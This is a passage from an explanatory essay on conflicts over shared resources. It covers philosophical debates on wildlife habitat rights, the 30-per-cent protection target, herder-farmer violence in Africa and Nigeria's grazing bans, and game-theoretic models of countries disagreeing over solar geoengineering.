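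Some critics found this inconsistent. James Sterba asked how a belief in equal worth could allow a museum to outweigh the lives of the animals on the site. Bryan Norton pointed out that nobody would accept such reasoning about people. A city could not take land that homeless people need to survive, build a museum on it and make amends by helping other homeless people elsewhere. Taylor thought that equal worth rules out bias but allows harm for a good enough moral reason. That doesn't explain why a museum is a good enough reason to kill an animal but not a person.

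Emmerman-Mazner makes a different objection, that Taylor's rules have no place for an interest that is exploitative but also matters deeply. Her example is the whale hunt of the Makah, a Native American people in Washington State, who killed a grey whale in 1999 with harpoons and a rifle. They did not need the meat to survive. If the hunt counts as exploitation, Taylor's rules put it in the same category as a trade in leopard skins, regardless of its importance to a community whose way of life is under threat. If it counts as a respectful tradition, the rules may permit it, but the Makah would then owe amends, and nobody knows how to make amends to a dead whale or its companions.

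She would not allow the hunt. She suggests that the Makah could keep their traditions alive without killing whales, and that the US government should repair some of the wrongs it has done them. More broadly, she proposes looking at each conflict in its full context, including people's ties to their families and cultures, and repairing the damage to people as well as animals when someone has to give something up. Her approach describes the conflict better than Taylor's does, but it gives less guidance to an official who has to decide whether to allow a hunt. Some Makah elders also opposed the hunt, so it isn't obvious whose account of the tradition should count. In 2024 the US government cleared the way for the tribe to hunt up to 25 grey whales over ten years, though the tribe still needed a permit.

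Taylor's ranking also resolves fewer conflicts than it seems to, because most displacement on land comes from growing food, which is a basic interest. Cropland accounts for half of all the plant growth that people appropriate. The ranking provides a stronger argument against producing food that people could replace. Grazing land covers three times the area of cropland, and most people in rich countries could eat well with less beef and lamb. But grazing meets a basic need for herders who have no other living.

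### Owning the land, or ruling it

Some philosophers and lawyers would give wild animals rights to the places they live in. In *Animal Property Rights* (2015), John Hadley argues that wild animals should have a property right in the territory they use. A landowner who wanted to change that territory would first have to negotiate with a human guardian who understood the animals' needs. In the wetland example, the ducks' guardian would agree with the shoot owner about the water but oppose the shooting.

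Steve Cooke also defends a right to habitat, based on animals' interest in it. How much the right protects depends on what that interest is. If animals only need somewhere suitable to live, a developer could satisfy the right by moving them to another wood. But moving them would violate the right if they have an interest in staying where they know the food, the dangers and their neighbours.

Karen Bradshaw, a law professor, suggests in *Wildlife as Property Owners* (2020) that existing law could let trustees hold land for wildlife, as they already do for small children. A child's trustee manages the property and has a legal duty to act for the child's benefit. This is the most practical of the proposals because it needs no agreement about what animals deserve. But a trust protects only the land that someone gives it, and owners are most likely to give land that nobody wants to farm.

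Both guardians and trustees would represent animals whose interests conflict. Wolves and deer need the same forest, but the deer would do better if the wolves left. Bradshaw avoids part of this problem by having trustees manage land for the wildlife community as a whole, though this may still harm a particular deer.

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that wild animals form communities that can look after themselves, and that people should treat those communities as sovereign nations rather than as landowners. Under their proposal, people could keep their existing towns and farms but should not settle more wild land. They would have to limit the harm that spills over from their territory, such as pollution and deaths on roads. They could help after a disaster but should not try to run the animals' lives. People and animals would share places that both need or that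 animals migrate through.

Oscar Horta and Alasdair Cochrane have questioned whether wild animals have the competence that sovereignty requires. Many species produce huge numbers of young, most of which soon starve or get eaten. If a human state failed its citizens that badly, other countries might feel bound to step in. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that hunting and being hunted are part of how wild communities live, and that large-scale interference would destroy their independence. This reply is more persuasive for elephants than for frogs, because elephants raise few young and look after them for years.

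A sovereign state can usually also defend its border or find allies who will. Wild animals would depend on people to write and enforce the rules, and to respect the border even if they want the animals' land. The proposals would still make it harder to take habitat without anyone noticing or objecting, which could matter a great deal.

### Thirty per cent by 2030

Governments have put more effort into reserves than into any of these rights. In December 2022 nearly 200 countries agreed to protect at least 30 per cent of the world's land and inland waters, and 30 per cent of its seas, by 2030. According to a 2024 United Nations report, 17.6 per cent of land and inland waters and 8.4 per cent of the sea were protected.

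Ecologists commonly use a rule of thumb that the number of species in an area tends to rise with roughly the fourth root of its size. Under this rule, if people cleared all but a typical 30 per cent of a habitat, about 74 per cent of its species would eventually remain, since 0.3 to the power of 0.25 is 0.74. The rule doesn't estimate how many animals each species would have left, and large animals that need a lot of space would probably suffer most.

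*Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compares the medium-sized and large mammals at 73 sites in the Caatinga, a dry forest region in north-east Brazil, with those that a model predicts once lived there. Counting one animal of each species, the combined body weight at an average site fell from 390 kilograms to 90. The sites with the highest remaining weight were in protected areas. Reserves probably saved some of these animals, and governments probably also put reserves where animals had survived.

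The location of reserves matters at least as much as their size. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff showed in 2009 that most countries' reserves lean towards high, steep and remote land, which faces less pressure from farmers anyway. The figures from Matej and colleagues imply that wilderness still covers about 36 per cent of the land they mapped but accounts for only 24 per cent of that land's potential plant growth. Governments could therefore meet the whole target on land by protecting wilderness, without taking any farmland out of use, though this would at least stop farmers from moving into the wilderness later.

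Protecting fertile land would help displaced animals more, but it costs more and affects more people. The 2022 agreement calls for respect for the rights of indigenous peoples and local communities. The Batwa had no such protection, and reserves have also left African herders with less land. If people keep eating the same food, some of the farming that a reserve prevents will move elsewhere. Europe's wolves returned more easily because farmers were already leaving the hills.

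## Herders and farmers who use the same land in Africa

Unlike people and gorillas, African herders and farmers can bargain with each other, and in many places they have long had an arrangement that suits both. About a fifth of Africans get most of their income from livestock, and many of them move their herds with the seasons, a practice called *transhumance*. In the wet season, farmers grow crops on the better soil while herders keep their animals on poorer land, where there is enough rain for wild grass to grow. In the dry season, when the grass stops growing and the crops have been harvested, the herders walk their animals to the farmers' fields, which may be hundreds of kilometres away. The animals eat what is left of the crops, and their manure fertilises the soil.

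Herders and farmers share land according to rules. In 1959 the anthropologist Derrick Stenning described how the Fulani, a West African people, many of whom keep cattle, obtained rights to pasture, water and cattle tracks from the people they recognised as the owners. In Cameroon, Mbororo herders and Gbaya farmers give each other gifts to keep up their friendship.

### When the herds arrive early

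If the rain fails on the poorer land, the grass runs out before the harvest, and herders have to move early or lose animals. Fights can quickly break out when cattle enter fields with standing crops, whatever the reason. In early August 2026, a herd strayed into a soybean farm in Niger State, in central Nigeria, and at least four farmers were seriously injured trying to keep the animals out, according to allAfrica's *As COP17 Nears, Nigeria's Rangelands Crisis Deepens, Threatening Farmers, Pastoral Livelihoods* (2026).

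Herders and farmers could often both gain from a deal. Suppose bringing the herd a month early would save cattle worth 60 and destroy crops worth 30. If the herder paid the farmer between 30 and 60, both would be better off than if the herd stayed away. But a herder in a drought has little cash, and a promise to pay next year is hard to enforce against someone who may not come back. The herd also crosses many farmers' fields, and each farmer would have to agree.

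Whether farmers tolerate herds that arrive early depends largely on how often droughts come. A farmer who expects one bad year in twenty may forgive a herd that arrives early and damages part of a crop, because the manure from the other nineteen years is worth more than the loss. If herds come early every second year, the farmer has less reason to protect the relationship. In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, rainfall was below its long-run average in 36 of the 47 years up to 2017.

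McGuirk and Nunn (2024), in *Transhumant Pastoralism, Climate Change and Conflict in Africa*, tested whether dry years really lead to violence in this way. The study appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. They divided Africa into squares of half a degree, about 55 kilometres on each side, and recorded whether each square had any deadly conflict in each year from 1989 to 2018. The conflict data came from Uppsala University in Sweden. For each square they found the nearest neighbouring ethnic group, and used older ethnographic records to estimate how much of that group's living traditionally came from migrating herds. Their model has this form:

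chance of conflict = *a* × (neighbours' rain) + *b* × (neighbours' rain × neighbours' reliance on migrating herds) + other terms

The other terms include the rain in the square itself and in the territory of the group that lives there, as well as *fixed effects*, which are separate constants for each square and for each country in each year. The constants for squares account for anything permanent about a place, such as its soil or an old feud, while those for country and year account for anything that affects a whole country in one year, such as a change of government. The regression therefore compares each square with itself in years when its neighbours had more or less rain, relative to other squares in the same country.

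They found that *a* was close to zero and *b* was −0.011. So each centimetre of monthly rain lost by neighbours who live entirely off migrating herds adds 1.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of conflict in the square. Most such groups also have other sources of food. For the median group, an unusually dry year (one standard deviation below average) raises the risk from 3.5 to 4.3 per cent. The same shortfall among neighbours who don't migrate with herds has almost no effect, and neither does a lack of rain in the square itself.

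Drought might cause violence for other reasons, so McGuirk and Nunn checked several things that should be true if early herds are to blame:

- Groups that move without herds, or keep herds without moving, should not have the same effect on their neighbours. They don't.
- Poor plant growth on the herders' land should matter as much as poor rainfall, because the animals need the plants. It does. Heat, which affects plant growth there much less than rain does, has no clear effect.
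- The violence should occur on farmland. The effect is clear in farming areas and not in others.
- It should occur while crops are in the fields. For neighbours who live entirely from migrating herds, a dry year raises conflict by 46 per cent in the growing season and 19 per cent in the dry season.

The last result is weaker than it looks because, although the dry-season figure could easily be due to chance, the data don't show that it is zero. Even so, many theories of drought and violence would predict the opposite, more fighting in the dry season, when water is scarcest. Together the tests are good evidence that the timing of the herds' arrival matters.

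### What makes a dry year more dangerous

McGuirk and Nunn then looked for conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect. The table shows how much a dry year changes the risk of conflict near neighbours who live entirely from migrating herds, in countries near the bottom and top of the range on two measures. The second dataset, from the monitoring group ACLED, includes more small clashes.

| | Uppsala data | ACLED data |
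|---|---|---|
| Little protected land | +29% | +1% |
| Much protected land | +52% | +26% |
| Herding groups have no national power | +58% | +82% |
| Herding groups have a large share | +7% | −7% |

Reserves set aside for wildlife can close pastures and block the routes between them. The difference between countries with little protected land and those with a lot is statistically clear only in the ACLED data. This difference comes from reserves elsewhere in the country, which suggests that herders who lose land in one place take their animals to another.

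Farming aid didn't clearly change the effect of a dry year. Better yields on farmland don't feed a herd whose pasture has failed, and irrigation can turn grazing land into fields. In Tufts Now, a university news service, McGuirk is more hopeful about new World Bank projects that help herders cope with drought.

The result on political power is the most striking of these, but McGuirk and Nunn call it "merely correlational". Herding groups hold little power in most countries. Their share is largest in Mauritania, which is mostly desert and differs from Nigeria or Kenya in many other ways. A government that includes herders may protect their routes and settle disputes more fairly, but countries that share power may also be more peaceful for other reasons.

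### Scarcity or bad government?

In the 1990s the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon argued that shortages of cropland, water and forests help cause violence in poor countries. Shortages can push people to migrate and weaken governments that might otherwise keep order. He traced these shortages to environmental damage, population growth, and powerful groups taking more than their share.

Critics of the scarcity view think it gives too little weight to politics. Benjaminsen, Alinon and colleagues (2012), in *Does Climate Change Drive Land-Use Conflicts in the Sahel?*, studied 820 land disputes that reached the appeal court in Mopti, a region of Mali where the Niger river spreads into an inland delta. They compared the cases from 1992 to 2009 with the climate in the same years and found little connection. They instead blamed the spread of farmers' fields across herders' routes, people who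 took advantage of a weakening state to grab land, and corrupt officials. An official who can take money from both sides of a dispute has little reason to settle it for good.

Benjaminsen, Eyebiyi and Poudiougou reach a similar conclusion in *Land, violent conflicts and migration*, which uses twelve case studies from five countries to argue that the loss of land to others is a central cause of conflict in the region. International Crisis Group, which studies wars and how to end them, similarly points out that fighting in the central Sahel sometimes breaks out where resources are plentiful but no authority can settle who may use them.

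The Mopti study contradicts McGuirk and Nunn less than it seems to, because they also found that a lack of rain in a place has little effect on conflict there. Conflict depends mainly on rainfall where the herds come from, so a comparison of disputes with local weather could miss the effect. Court cases are also a different measure from killings, since a herder who passes through in a bad year may fight, pay or leave without the dispute ever reaching court.

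McGuirk and Nunn's method cannot show that government matters less than rain, because their fixed effects deliberately remove whatever stays the same in a place, such as a corrupt court or a cattle track that someone ploughed up decades ago. Such causes could account for much of the risk of conflict. By their figures, the yearly risk is 3.5 per cent normally and 4.3 per cent after a drought, so about four-fifths of the risk in a dry year would exist without the drought.

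Benjaminsen, in *Does climate change cause conflicts in the Sahel?*, accepts that droughts may increase tensions but calls the link between climate change and conflict "negligible". That understates the link, since adding nearly a quarter to the risk of deadly conflict is not negligible. But he is probably right that blaming the weather excuses governments too easily. Blocked routes and distrusted courts help to explain why herders and farmers can't get through a drought peacefully, even if the drought can explain why violence breaks out in a particular year.

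### Religion

Most of Nigeria's herders are Fulani and Muslim, while farmers in the centre and south are mostly Christian. *The role of droughts and religious cleavages in pastoralist conflict in Nigeria* (Koopmans, Meierrieks and Tuki, 2026) divided the country into squares of the same size as McGuirk and Nunn's and used data from 1997 to 2020. It found that drought made violence involving herders more likely in mainly Christian areas, but found no such increase where the farmers were largely Muslim too.

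Their explanation is that a shared faith helps people settle disputes. Both sides can go to a religious leader they respect, and they may accept the same rules about property and violence. DW's *Nigeria* (2026) quotes Koopmans as saying that droughts make conflict worse "where there is this religious divide". If he is right, a shared religion helps to settle disputes that people elsewhere would take to a trusted court.

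McGuirk and Nunn's results barely changed when they took account of each group's religion, but this does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding. They tested whether the effect of migrating herds was really an effect of the herders being Muslim. They did not test whether it mattered that the herders and farmers had different religions.

Muslim and Christian parts of Nigeria differ in more than religion. The mainly Muslim north is drier, and herders tend to leave it in a drought, so the mainly Christian centre receives many of the animals. Herders who arrive there may be strangers to the farmers in several ways. A better test of religion's effect would compare Muslim and Christian villages on the same herding routes.

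In a survey in Kaduna State, Christians were more likely to blame the violence on religion, and Muslims were more likely to mention drought and competition for resources. The survey can't show who is right, but the disagreement is an obstacle to peace. Farmers can offer herders pasture if they think that is what the herders want, but they have little reason to believe any offer would satisfy herders who they think want to drive out Christians.

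### How much of the violence is about farming and herding?

Estimates of the scale of the conflict vary with what researchers count. McGuirk and Nunn counted every deadly conflict in the Uppsala data, regardless of who fought or why. Those data include two opponents only if their fighting caused at least 25 deaths in some year and at least one of them is an organised group, such as an army or a militia, so many village fights are left out. In these data, the effect of dry years appears mainly in conflicts that involve the state. Fights between other groups show no clear effect there, but they do in ACLED's broader records.

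Jihadist groups take part in this violence and recruit in areas where herders and farmers are already in dispute. Dry years raised the risk of jihadist and other conflicts by about the same number of percentage points, but the proportional increase was far larger for jihadist conflict because it started from a much lower level. McGuirk and Nunn calculate that there would have been 31 per cent less jihadist conflict if rainfall had been one standard deviation higher throughout the period. An attack recorded as religious war may have begun as a dispute over grazing.

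The Fulani are a herding people, so calling attackers "Fulani" can make other kinds of violence look like disputes over pasture. The United States Commission on International Religious Freedom, a government advisory body, estimates that 30,000 Fulani militants operate in Nigeria. It says that violence linked to them killed more members of religious communities over the past year than insurgents or criminal gangs did. But armed groups also kidnap people for ransom, and a kidnapping isn't a dispute over pasture just because the kidnappers are Fulani. The Nigerian lawyer Gloria Mabeiam Ballason told DW that the authorities release too little information for outsiders to check the scale of the threat.

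In a World Bank survey of households in central Nigeria covering 2010 to 2017, 55 per cent of the conflicts that affected households were about land or other resources, compared with 21 per cent for terrorism. Counts of deaths leave out most of the harm. According to IFPRI's *Beyond the violence*, a woman farmer in rural south-western Nigeria in 2023–24 had a 40 per cent chance of living in a household that lost crops to such violence, and about a one in eight chance of living in one where someone was assaulted.

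Fear also changes how people farm. Nigerian households in areas with violent conflict plant fewer trees and other crops that take years to bring a return, and those that expect trouble with herders use less fertiliser. Herders also have animals stolen and routes closed, but there is much less research on their losses. *Beyond Scarcity* (2026), by the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue and adelphi, notes that farming and herding often overlap within the same communities, so the two groups are not always distinct.

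### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

However much of the violence is about land, reducing that part requires rules for who may use the land and when. The best-known argument about such rules comes from *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), in which the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to every herder. Each herder gets the full gain from adding a cow but shares the damage from overgrazing with all the others, so each keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined.

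Suppose ten herders have ten cows each, and a cow is worth 200 minus the total number of cows on the pasture. With 100 cows, each is worth 100, and each herder's cows are worth 1,000. If one herder adds a cow, every cow falls in value to 99. That herder's 11 cows are now worth 1,089, a gain of 89, while the other nine herders lose 90 between them. The others have the same reason to add cows. They stop at about 180 cows, when each herder's cows are worth about 360. All ten would have been better off if they had agreed to stop at 100.

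Hardin thought the remedy was private property or state control. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that many communities had managed shared land and water for centuries without either. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred people from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check this, and nobody could profit by buying extra cows for the summer.

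Ostrom looked for what the successful cases had in common. The users knew who had a right to the resource and where its boundaries were. The rules fitted local conditions, and most of the people who had to follow them could help to change them. Someone who answered to the users watched for cheating, and penalties started small and rose with repeated offences. People could settle disputes cheaply, and the government let them run their own affairs. Where a resource was large, local groups worked within larger ones. Hardin later conceded that his argument applied to a commons that nobody manages.

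The seasonal arrangement in Africa met many of these conditions. Herders asked permission, everyone knew when the harvest ended, and the same families came back each year. But Törbel's villagers lived beside their pasture all year, while herders may pass dozens of villages and spend only a few days near each. Drought makes the arrangement harder to maintain because herders then go to places where nobody knows them. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding charity, reports that farmers in Adamawa State in Nigeria clearly distinguish herders who live in the area from those who come from outside.

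### Keeping the routes open

A migration corridor is a strip of land that farmers leave unploughed so that herds can pass. It works only if it stays open from end to end. A farmer who ploughs a few hundred metres of it gains a field, but every herd on the route must then detour through other people's crops. This is a version of Hardin's problem in which the farmers, rather than the herders, gain individually by damaging a shared resource. If a corridor crosses 30 villages and each independently has a 98 per cent chance of keeping its section open, the chance that the whole route stays open is only about 55 per cent.

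No village can protect a whole herding corridor alone, so corridors need an authority that covers their full length and that both herders and farmers trust. Farmers often object to corridors because they take up land that could grow crops, and paying the villages along the route could reduce this opposition. Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali and Mauritania have laws that protect herders' land rights, but in Adamawa, even herders who have used the same grazing land and campsites for years have no guarantee that they can keep them. Northern Nigeria set aside more than 400 grazing reserves in the 1960s, but officials never formally marked out most of them.

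### Banning open grazing

Many Nigerian states have instead banned open grazing. Ekiti, in the south-west, did so in 2016, and Benue and Taraba, in the centre, followed in 2017. Ekiti's law allows cattle to graze only on ranches that the governor has approved, and it treats a herder who carries a gun as a terrorist. Benue requires a ranch permit for all grazing. In May 2021 the governors of 17 southern states announced that they intended to ban open grazing. In July they set a deadline of 1 September, but only five states met it.

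Hufschmidt and Ume (2023), in *Conflicts and Political Intervention*, compared places on either side of the borders of 13 states with bans, using data from 2010 to 2022. Conflict between herders and farmers fell just inside those borders and rose just outside them, in states without a ban. It rose slightly across the banning states as a whole, partly because of more clashes with security forces. They also found fewer deaths, but gave this little weight because the number varied so much from year to year.

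Grasse and Pavlik (2024) found in *Climate Change, Conservation, and Conflict* that the bans made conflict deadlier. They used newspaper-based records that include more small incidents than ACLED does. After a state passed a ban, yearly deaths in conflicts over land rose by nearly 1 per 100,000 residents, and deaths in conflicts over cattle grazing rose by about the same amount. The increase was larger in years with little rain.

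They explain this with a model in which each group divides its effort between working and fighting over land. A law that protects farmers' claims also makes herding less profitable, so herders have less to lose by fighting. Suppose the disputed land is worth 20 and the law at first protects both groups equally, at a level of 1. Each group then puts 4 units of effort into fighting. If the law doubles the farmers' protection, farmers cut their fighting to 2.4 units, but herders raise theirs to 7.9, so the total rises from 8 to 10.3.

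In the model, herders end up with two-thirds of the disputed land after the ban, up from half before it. This doesn't fit well with the evidence that bans push herders into neighbouring states. The result follows from the assumption that stronger rights for farmers sharply reduce what herders can earn from peaceful work. If herders could easily find other pasture or another job, the result would be different.

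*Essays on Anti-Open Grazing Laws in Nigeria*, a dissertation, reports a more favourable result in Ekiti state, with less conflict from two years after the ban. It also finds a similar but statistically unclear fall in neighbouring Ondo, where conflict should have risen if the ban had only moved it next door. A ban may work better in a small state that can enforce it. But if a ban causes some of the violence in neighbouring states, comparing the state with them can make the ban look better than it is.

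Benue is an example of how enforcement can fail. In allAfrica's *How Nigeria's Grazing Law Also Shapes Land Divisions and Violence*, the sociologist Victor Onyilor Achem draws on 40 interviews and on group discussions in the worst-affected districts. He found that the state's grazing law reduced damage to crops but deepened distrust. Farmers saw it as protection and herders as punishment. The state's livestock guards lacked resources, and the federal government, which controls the police, considered the law discriminatory. The president at the time, Muhammadu Buhari, was Fulani, but this did not bring peace while the state and federal governments worked against each other, which is a reason for caution about McGuirk and Nunn's result on power.

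By Ostrom's standards, the bans were poorly designed because herders had little part in writing them and the penalties could be severe from the start. In 2018, after violence had driven about 300,000 people from their homes in central Nigeria, International Crisis Group urged Benue to stop enforcing its ban and help herders move to ranches in stages.

### Moving the cattle to ranches

A ranch separates herding from farming with a fence, but someone has to provide the land, and the herders need money for fences, wells and fodder. Under Benue's law, herders had to find most of this themselves, though they often owned no land.

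Nigeria's federal government now wants more ranches, but states control most of the land. In August 2026 Benue's governor, Hyacinth Alia, said nobody could take any part of the state for ranching without the consent of its government and people (Mbachii, 2026, *Benue governor rejects federal government's ranching plan*). Two south-eastern states are developing ranches, while neighbouring Anambra has no immediate plans for one (Premium Times, 2026, *Two South-east states developing integrated ranches to curb herder-farmer clashes*). These projects are too new to show whether they reduce violence.

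Ranches suit the wetter south better than the dry north, where herders move partly because rain is patchy. Suppose the grass in each of two districts fails one year in five, independently of the other. A rancher in one district runs out of grass one year in five on average, while a herder who can use both runs out only one year in 25. Real droughts often hit both districts at once, so moving helps less than this, but it still helps. A rancher who can't move needs stored fodder or the money to buy it. Otherwise, the cattle will leave the ranch in the next drought and eat someone's crops.

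## Countries that prefer different global temperatures

Countries share one atmosphere, so they can't each choose a different global temperature, whereas herders and farmers can fence off land or take turns using it. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2018), in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, give the example of two countries whose average temperatures were 16°C and 10°C before industrial times. Suppose both have warmed by 3 degrees and both economies do best at 13°C, roughly the figure that Marshall Burke and colleagues found in 2015 when they compared economic growth with temperature. The hotter country would then want the world to be 6 degrees cooler, and the other would want it to stay as it is. If each country instead aimed for the midpoint between 13°C and its pre-industrial average, the global temperatures they preferred would still differ by 3 degrees.

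So far no government has been able to act on such a preference. Cutting emissions slows warming but takes a long time to reverse it. *Solar Radiation Management*, a memo from the French research institute Ifri, cites a United Nations forecast that warming could peak at 2.2 to 3.6°C this century.

### Cooling the planet with sulphur

*Solar geoengineering* means cooling the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. In the most studied method, aircraft would release sulphur into the stratosphere, where it would form a haze of tiny acid droplets. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree.

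The aircraft would fly at 16 to 25 kilometres, according to Ocean Visions' *State of Approach*. Air at that height mixes slowly with the air below, so a droplet can stay up for a year or more. But the aircraft would have to keep replacing the haze for as long as people wanted the cooling. If the flights stopped suddenly, the warming that the haze had masked would return within years.

Lazard (2026) notes in *Planetary Power* that the global temperature could start to fall within months of the first large flights to release sulphur. But some regions would cool more than others, and climate models disagree about whether certain places would get more rain or less. Sulphur can also damage the ozone layer and people's health, and carbon dioxide would keep making the oceans more acidic. Pilots could partly control where the cooling occurs by releasing more sulphur at some latitudes than at others,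 but winds would carry the haze around the world, so no country could limit the cooling to its own territory.

### Cheap, but not for everyone

*Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) puts the cost of a large programme at tens of billions of dollars a year. A programme costing 30 billion would equal about 3 per cent of the roughly 916 billion dollars the United States spent on its military in 2023. Several governments could afford it, and the largest companies might be able to as well.

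Getting suitable aircraft and bases would be a bigger obstacle than money. Horton and colleagues considered a programme that would cool the world by 1°C by mid-century. It would need roughly a hundred to several hundred aircraft that can carry heavy loads far above the height of airliners, and no such aircraft exists yet. Only about ten countries have the industry to build them, and the manufacturers depend so heavily on their governments that they would be unlikely to act without approval. The aircraft would also need bases in or near the tropics on both sides of the equator.

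A country that began such flights would have to withstand pressure from any others that objected. Horton and colleagues think only the United States and China could withstand strong opposition. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) similarly reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the global temperature. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018) notes that sanctions or military threats might deter a small state, but other countries might have few ways to stop a powerful one.

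These conclusions apply to a very fast programme, which Horton and colleagues themselves don't consider sensible. A slower one would need fewer aircraft at first and might provoke less opposition, so more countries might manage it. Still, only a few countries could afford a programme alone.

### The free driver

Countries tend to cut their emissions too little because each pays for its own cuts while everyone gets the benefit. Economists call a country that leaves the work to others a free rider. In 2012 Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman pointed out that solar geoengineering could cause the opposite problem. If cooling is very cheap, the country that wants the most of it, which they called a *free driver*, will keep cooling the planet until the temperature suits it, whatever the others want.

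Suppose five countries want 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4 degrees of cooling, and each can afford as much as it wants. The world gets 4 degrees, because the country that wants 4 can act alone and the others can't undo the cooling.

In 2015 Weitzman proposed a treaty under which countries vote on the level of cooling, and any increase needs more than a simple majority. Suppose one degree too much cooling harms a country three times as much as one degree too little. If all countries count equally, a little more cooling does more good than harm only when more than three-quarters of them want it, so the treaty should require a three-quarters majority. The proposal is an elegant way to decide how much cooling there should be, but it doesn't explain why a free driver would join the treaty, or stay in it after losing a vote.

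### Two countries, one thermostat

Heyen and colleagues built a model in which cooling the planet has a cost and another country that objects can counteract it by warming the planet, which they call *counter-geoengineering*. That country might release a chemical that neutralises the acid haze, or a powerful greenhouse gas that offsets the haze's cooling effect.

Their two countries, A and B, each choose how much to cool. Country *i* has a loss of

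(*b*/2)(*Tᵢ* − *T*)² + (*c*/2)*gᵢ*²

where *Tᵢ* is the amount of cooling it would like, *gᵢ* is the amount it produces and *T* is the total, *g*ₐ + *g*ᵦ. A negative *gᵢ* means warming. The first part is the harm from a temperature that the country doesn't like, and the second is what it spends. Because both parts are squared, missing the ideal by 2 degrees is four times as bad as missing it by 1.

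Let *b* be 5 and *c* be 1, and suppose A wants 3 degrees of cooling and B wants 1. If neither country does anything, A loses 22.5 and B loses 2.5.

If only cooling is possible, A cools until the cost of a little more cooling equals its benefit. That happens when 5(3 − *g*ₐ) = *g*ₐ, so A cools by 2.5 degrees. B then has more cooling than it wants, so it adds none. A is the free driver, and B is worse off than if nobody had acted.

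If B can also warm the planet, it will always do some warming, because a small amount costs it almost nothing. When A cools by 2.5 degrees, B does best to warm by 1.25. A then does best to cool by 3.5 degrees, B to warm by 2.1, and A to cool by 4.3. The steps get smaller until A is cooling by 5.9 degrees and B is warming by 4.1. In the model, both countries foresee this and go straight to those levels.

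| | A cools by | B cools by | Total cooling | A's loss | B's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 |
| Only cooling is possible | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| B can also warm | 5.9 | −4.1 | 1.8 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 31.0 |
| Best joint plan | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 |

When the two countries work against each other, the temperature ends up almost the same as under the best joint plan, but the total loss is five times as large. About 26 of the 31 units of loss come from the cooling and warming themselves, which mostly cancel each other out. Both countries would have been better off if B had never been able to warm the planet.

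### Clash, moratorium or joint plan

Before they act, the countries in the model can sign one of two treaties. One is the joint plan that minimizes their combined loss. The other is a moratorium, under which neither country cools or warms the planet. Each country signs only if the treaty leaves it better off than acting alone, and neither can pay the other to agree.

In the example, both would sign the joint plan even if B couldn't warm the planet. A would give up about 0.6 degrees of cooling, but B would share the work, which would cut A's spending from 3.1 to 0.5. If B can warm the planet, A has a much stronger reason to sign, since the alternative is a loss of 21.

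The result depends on the gap between the two ideals. In the table, their average is always 2 degrees of cooling, and the costs are the same as before.

| Gap between ideals | If only cooling is possible | If warming is possible too |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.4 degrees | Both cool | Both cool |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | A cools alone | Clash |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | A cools alone | Joint plan |
| 1.0 to 2.1 | Joint plan | Joint plan |
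| Over 2.2 | A cools alone | Moratorium |

Surprisingly, the clash occurs when the countries nearly agree. Suppose A wants 2.3 degrees of cooling and B wants 1.7. B loses only 0.2 in a clash, because it needs to warm the planet by just 0.6 degrees to get close to its ideal. It would lose 0.6 under the joint plan, mainly because it would have to pay for half the cooling. So B refuses, and A loses 3.5 instead of 0.8. A could easily afford to pay B to sign, so this clash depends on assuming that countries can't pay each other. Heyen and colleagues left out payments because voters and politicians often reject them.

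When the countries want very different temperatures, a clash would be so damaging that even A would accept a moratorium. But the moratorium may still leave them with a large combined loss. If A wants 4 degrees of cooling and B wants none, the total loss is 40 under a moratorium, 34 if A cools alone and 21 under the joint plan. Both countries prefer either treaty to a clash, but A wants the joint plan and B wants the moratorium. Heyen and colleagues assume that the countries would choose the moratorium because it keeps things as they are. If A had more bargaining power, the threat of a clash could lead to the joint plan instead.

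They also tried to estimate realistic values for *b* and *c*. With those values, the hypothetical countries whose ideals are 6 degrees apart would sign a moratorium, and the pair 3 degrees apart would sign a joint plan. These predictions could easily be wrong. The estimates imply that one degree of cooling costs about 4 billion dollars, far below the later figure of tens of billions a year, and that being one degree away from its ideal costs a country only about 9 billion. If both figures are too low, the errors partly cancel, because the outcome depends on the ratio of *b* to *c*.

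In the model, the joint plan has the best prospects when warming costs around five times as much as cooling. If warming costs far more than that, B can't warm enough to worry A, and the free driver again controls the temperature.

### Free drivers in the laboratory

Nobody has yet cooled the planet on purpose, so economists have tested these ideas in experiments with students. For *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) recruited 144 students in Bologna, who played in teams of two. The instructions never mentioned the climate. Each team chose how much of something to "produce", and the total affected everyone.

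After some practice in pairs, the teams played 15 rounds in groups of six. In each group, two teams had an ideal total of 2, two had an ideal of 6 and two had an ideal of 10. Every team received 150 tokens a round, paid 4 for each unit it produced and lost 10 for each unit the total was above or below its ideal. A team with an ideal of 10 therefore gained 6 from each unit it added until the total reached 10.

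The best total for the group was 6, but the actual average was 9.8, and the teams that wanted 10 produced 86 per cent of it. The groups earned 82 per cent of the most they could have earned together, compared with the 75 per cent they would have earned if nobody had produced anything. Free driving was therefore better for the group than inaction, but the teams that wanted the most earned 65 per cent more than those that wanted the least.

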